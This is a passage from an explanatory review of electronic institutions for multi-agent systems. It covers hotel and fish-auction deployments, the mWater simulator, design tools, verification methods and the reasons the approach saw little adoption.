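In that version, a user agent showed forms to the receptionist, server agents fetched data and business rules, and a workflow engine determined the next step. The engine did not control what the agents told each other, which is the main thing an electronic institution controls. AMELI appears only in the plans for a later version. The 2,040 rooms are therefore evidence that hotels used agent-based software, but not an electronic institution.

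*Enabling Intelligent Organizations* (Robles Pompa, 2008), a doctoral thesis by one of the company's founders, reports that the system had moved closer to an electronic institution by 2008. About 800 employees in 80 hotels were using it, and it followed a simplified version of the electronic-institution model. When a receptionist enters a guest's dates, an institutional agent determines that a business-rule agent must validate them. That agent replies with the number of nights. Another rule assigns a room, and the receptionist can then save the reservation. The institutional agent accepts only messages that fit the current stage of this exchange.

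This is practical use, but limited. The institution regulated hotel employees' dealings with the hotel's own software, and the vendor supplied the agents, so it did not have to handle agents from strangers, which is the problem electronic institutions were meant to solve.

Robles Pompa says the benefits were faster processing, cheaper maintenance and a clearer division of labour between form designers and programmers, but gives no measurements. The company had an interest in a favourable result. The thesis also reports two drawbacks. Designers needed a deeper knowledge of the whole framework, and the team had to keep separate stores of forms and rules consistent with each other.

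### Bidding for sardines from a distance

The fish auctions were closer to the original idea. *MASFIT* (Cuni, Esteva and colleagues, 2004) describes a system that lets buyers send software agents to several auctions at once, where the agents compete with people in the hall. The auction houses of Tarragona and Vilanova took part in a pilot funded by the European Union. The designers specified the institution in ISLANDER and ran it on AMELI.

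The institution controlled which agents could enter, what information they received and how they bid. Each auction house still approved its own buyers, so an agent admitted to the federation could be allowed to bid at Tarragona but not at Vilanova.

The auction clock lowers the price every 250 milliseconds, so a buyer's agent running elsewhere might respond too late. Instead, the agent sends the highest price it would pay to a "remote control", an agent that belongs to the institution and runs on the auction house's computers. In one recorded run, three buyers set limits of 12.50, 12 and 10 euros for a lot of sardines. The remote control with the 12.50 limit bid at 12.40, the first price called that did not exceed its limit.

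Cuni and colleagues tested the system with two auction houses at a time and simulated two buying strategies. Some users checked whether the agents' bids seemed reasonable. The paper describes the system as entering commercial use in 2004 but gives no figures for users, sales or the effect on prices. A later review, *Infrastructures to Engineer Open Agent Environments by Means of Electronic Institutions* (de Jonge, Rodriguez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2015), gives none either. The evidence supports a pilot with real auction houses but does not show whether regular trading followed.

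### A water market without water

In *mWater, a Case Study for Modeling Virtual Markets*, Garrido, Giret and colleagues describe an institution for trading rights to use water in a closed basin. Traders can include farmers, utility companies and towns. The institution checks that a seller owns the right, offers a choice of auctions or face-to-face bargaining, and compares each deal with the basin's water plan before the parties sign a contract.

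Even after a contract is signed, other right-holders can file a grievance, which may change or overturn the transfer. The parties can try to negotiate a settlement, and if that fails, a jury can make a binding decision. The fish auction has no equivalent process, perhaps because selling a box of prawns seldom harms anyone outside the sale.

mWater was a demonstration. Its intended users were policy-makers, who could change a rule and watch simulated traders respond before changing the real law. Garrido Tejero, Botti Navarro and colleagues (2013), in *mWater prototype #3 review*, call it a "software demonstrator", and Giret, Garrido and colleagues, in *A MAS Decision Support Tool for Water-Right Markets*, likewise present it as a simulator. In another demonstration, Almajano, Trescak and colleagues, in *v-mWater*, put the market in a 3D virtual world so that people could negotiate alongside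 software agents.

De Jonge and colleagues describe two further applications for human users. In one, the institution serves as a lesson plan in which music students upload recordings and receive feedback. In the other, a group chooses museum images for a virtual exhibition. Members register interest in an image, discuss it, and then vote on whether to keep it. The review does not report how many people used either system or whether it helped them.

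### The cost of writing and running an institution

Each of the first electronic auction houses needed its own coordination software, which was expensive to write. ISLANDER and AMELI replaced much of that programming with specification, but somebody still had to describe the organisation in detail. The hotel project needed 615 scripts, 25 of them complex, to coordinate its agents, and 2,400 business rules in addition to its database queries. MASFIT's developers also had to write four kinds of staff agent before any buyer's agent could enter.

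De Jonge and colleagues identify another limitation of these tools, which is that a single designer had to finish the rules before launch and the rules could not change afterwards. The next generation let agents start institutions while a larger system was running. In one example, a customer orders a product and an auction selects the suppliers. The auctioneer program translates the resulting supply chain into a specification, and AMELI tracks whether each supplier does its part on time.

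A later web-based editor lets users write and launch their own institutions. It is simpler than ISLANDER but can express less. De Jonge and colleagues report that it greatly reduced programming effort, but they give no figures for time or cost.

People were harder to accommodate than software. The review describes three successive approaches:

| Interface | What a person sees | Who does the extra work |
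|---|---|---|
| General-purpose screen | A tree of scenes and a form for composing formal messages | The user, who has to learn the agents' language |
| Custom screen | An interface made for one institution | The designer, who has to program it |
| Generated web page | Buttons for the actions allowed at that moment | Software, which builds the page from the specification |

The generated page gets its information from a software agent that represents the user. Several times a second, the page requests an update, and the agent queries the user's governor for the available actions. Designers can also use these pages for testing, with people playing the parts of software agents that nobody has written yet.

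The latest generation in the review also replaces central servers with a peer-to-peer network, in which computers share the work. A program on each computer helps decide where to run each new governor or scene manager, though at the time of the review the choice was random. A computer can fail without stopping the whole institution, and each computer that joins adds capacity as well as demand.

Messages in such a network can pass through several computers, so participating agents could intercept or alter other agents' messages if they were part of it. De Jonge and colleagues therefore keep the agents outside the network and connect each one directly to its governor. A computer's owner could still tamper with the governor or scene manager running on it, the problem that Minsky and Ungureanu raised about local controllers. If bidders supplied the computers, random placement could put an auction's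 scene manager on a bidder's own machine. Restricting these components to trusted computers would reduce the risk but make the network less decentralised. The review includes no measurements of the network's speed or capacity.

### What can designers check before opening?

ISLANDER checks a specification's structure. One of the properties it checks is that every state in a scene is reachable from the start, and that a final state is reachable from every other state. The five-state fish auction by d'Inverno and colleagues shows what this involves:

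1. *Search forwards from the start.* The start leads to bidding, bidding leads to the price call and the winner declaration, and both of those lead to the end. The search reaches all five states.
2. *Search backwards from the end.* The end can follow the price call or the winner declaration, both of which follow bidding, which follows the start. This search also reaches all five states, so the protocol passes.

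If the designer forgets the arc from the winner declaration to the end, the forward search still succeeds, because the auction can end after a price call. But the backward search never reaches the winner declaration, which shows that the auction would get stuck after its first sale.

Such a search treats every arc as usable. If a constraint required each new bid to be higher than the last but lower than the opening price, the graph could pass the check even though bidding would soon become impossible.

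Model checking, which Huget and colleagues applied to electronic institutions in 2002, explores all the states that a model of the system can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated property. For an auction, a designer might ask whether the same box can ever be sold twice. If it can, the checker returns a sequence of messages that leads to the double sale. The number of states can grow very quickly, so designers usually have to simplify the model. Finding conflicts between norms takes a further check, such as Vasconcelos and Norman's comparison of the rules that create those norms.

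None of these checks predicts how well a market will work, which has to be tested by simulation. For this, the tools of Arcos and colleagues generate the outline of an agent from the specification, and developers add its decision-making. The results depend on the strategies developers choose, so a market that works well with cautious simulated buyers may fail with aggressive ones.

MASFIT also let buyers test their own agents on recorded or live auctions. Testing on recordings was quick but did not measure an agent's reaction speed. Testing in a live auction did, but the system ignored the agent's bids, so the buyer could not learn how competitors would respond to them.

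### Why did the approach not spread?

The developers of electronic institutions mostly attribute their limited use outside research to the tools. De Jonge and colleagues mention fixed rules, the amount of programming needed, and interfaces that required users to learn formal languages. Almajano and colleagues observe that most methods for building multi-agent systems ignore direct human participation. Murray-Rust, Papapanagiotou and Robertson (2016), in *Softening electronic institutions to support natural interaction*, tried to make institutions easier for people to use. More generally, Arcos and colleagues describe deployment and adoption as significant difficulties for open systems.

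These explanations are plausible, but they come from people describing problems they wanted to solve, not from studies of potential customers. The review also reports no commercial use resulting from better tools. The applications of the latest generation it covers were the music lessons and the museum exhibition.

Two further explanations are conjecture. The first is that few businesses in the 2000s had to deal with autonomous agents from strangers. Remote fish buyers, for example, could get much of what MASFIT offered without delegating their decisions to software. The trade magazine World Fishing describes a commercial network, begun by the fish market at Urk in the Netherlands, in which buyers log in to see supplies and prices at every connected market. The network's supplier had already built trading networks for fish in Norway and for vegetables in France and Belgium in the early 1990s.

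The second is that those who could most easily adopt an institution needed one least. A hotel company can install new software throughout its business, but it already controls that software and can correct it directly. An open market has more to gain from giving every agent a governor, but auction houses, sellers and buyers must all accept the arrangement before it is useful. The MASFIT houses insisted on approving their own buyers, which suggests that such parties guard their control carefully.

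The first obstacle has weakened now that language-model agents are common, but the second remains.

### Plans for buildings, cities and the internet

Ghoroghi's proposal for agents in buildings is still a research agenda. The control engineering that its verifier relies on exists, but nobody has built the institution.

One open question is which rules should be hard to change. Ghoroghi would let a tenant's agent relax the permitted temperature range by up to one degree, but would protect other rules with a more demanding procedure. A rule should be protected if letting the current parties change it could, at worst, do more harm than making it rigid. For example, a landlord and a tenant might agree to abolish a minimum temperature in return for lower rent. Future tenants would have to live with the result without having had a say, which is a reason to protect the minimum.

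In a renovation, an owner may pay for insulation while the tenant saves on heating, and neither knows what the work is worth to the other. Ghoroghi cites a theorem that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 about trade between two parties with private information. When it is uncertain whether a deal is worthwhile, no set of rules can guarantee at once that every worthwhile deal happens, that nobody expects to lose by taking part, and that no outside money is needed. Better software cannot remove this limit, so Ghoroghi proposes treating public subsidies as part of the design, which gives up the last condition to make the other two achievable.

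The agenda also covers city infrastructure during shocks, and its example is AntifragiCity, a project funded by the European Union. Lee and colleagues' programme for studying societies of AI agents is a research proposal too.

Other systems from 2026 have gone further, but only in controlled tests. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran their governance graph in a simulated market, and Marsden and colleagues ran their ledger in a simulated settlement. Large populations of agents already meet on Moltbook, a social network for software agents, but it is not an electronic institution.
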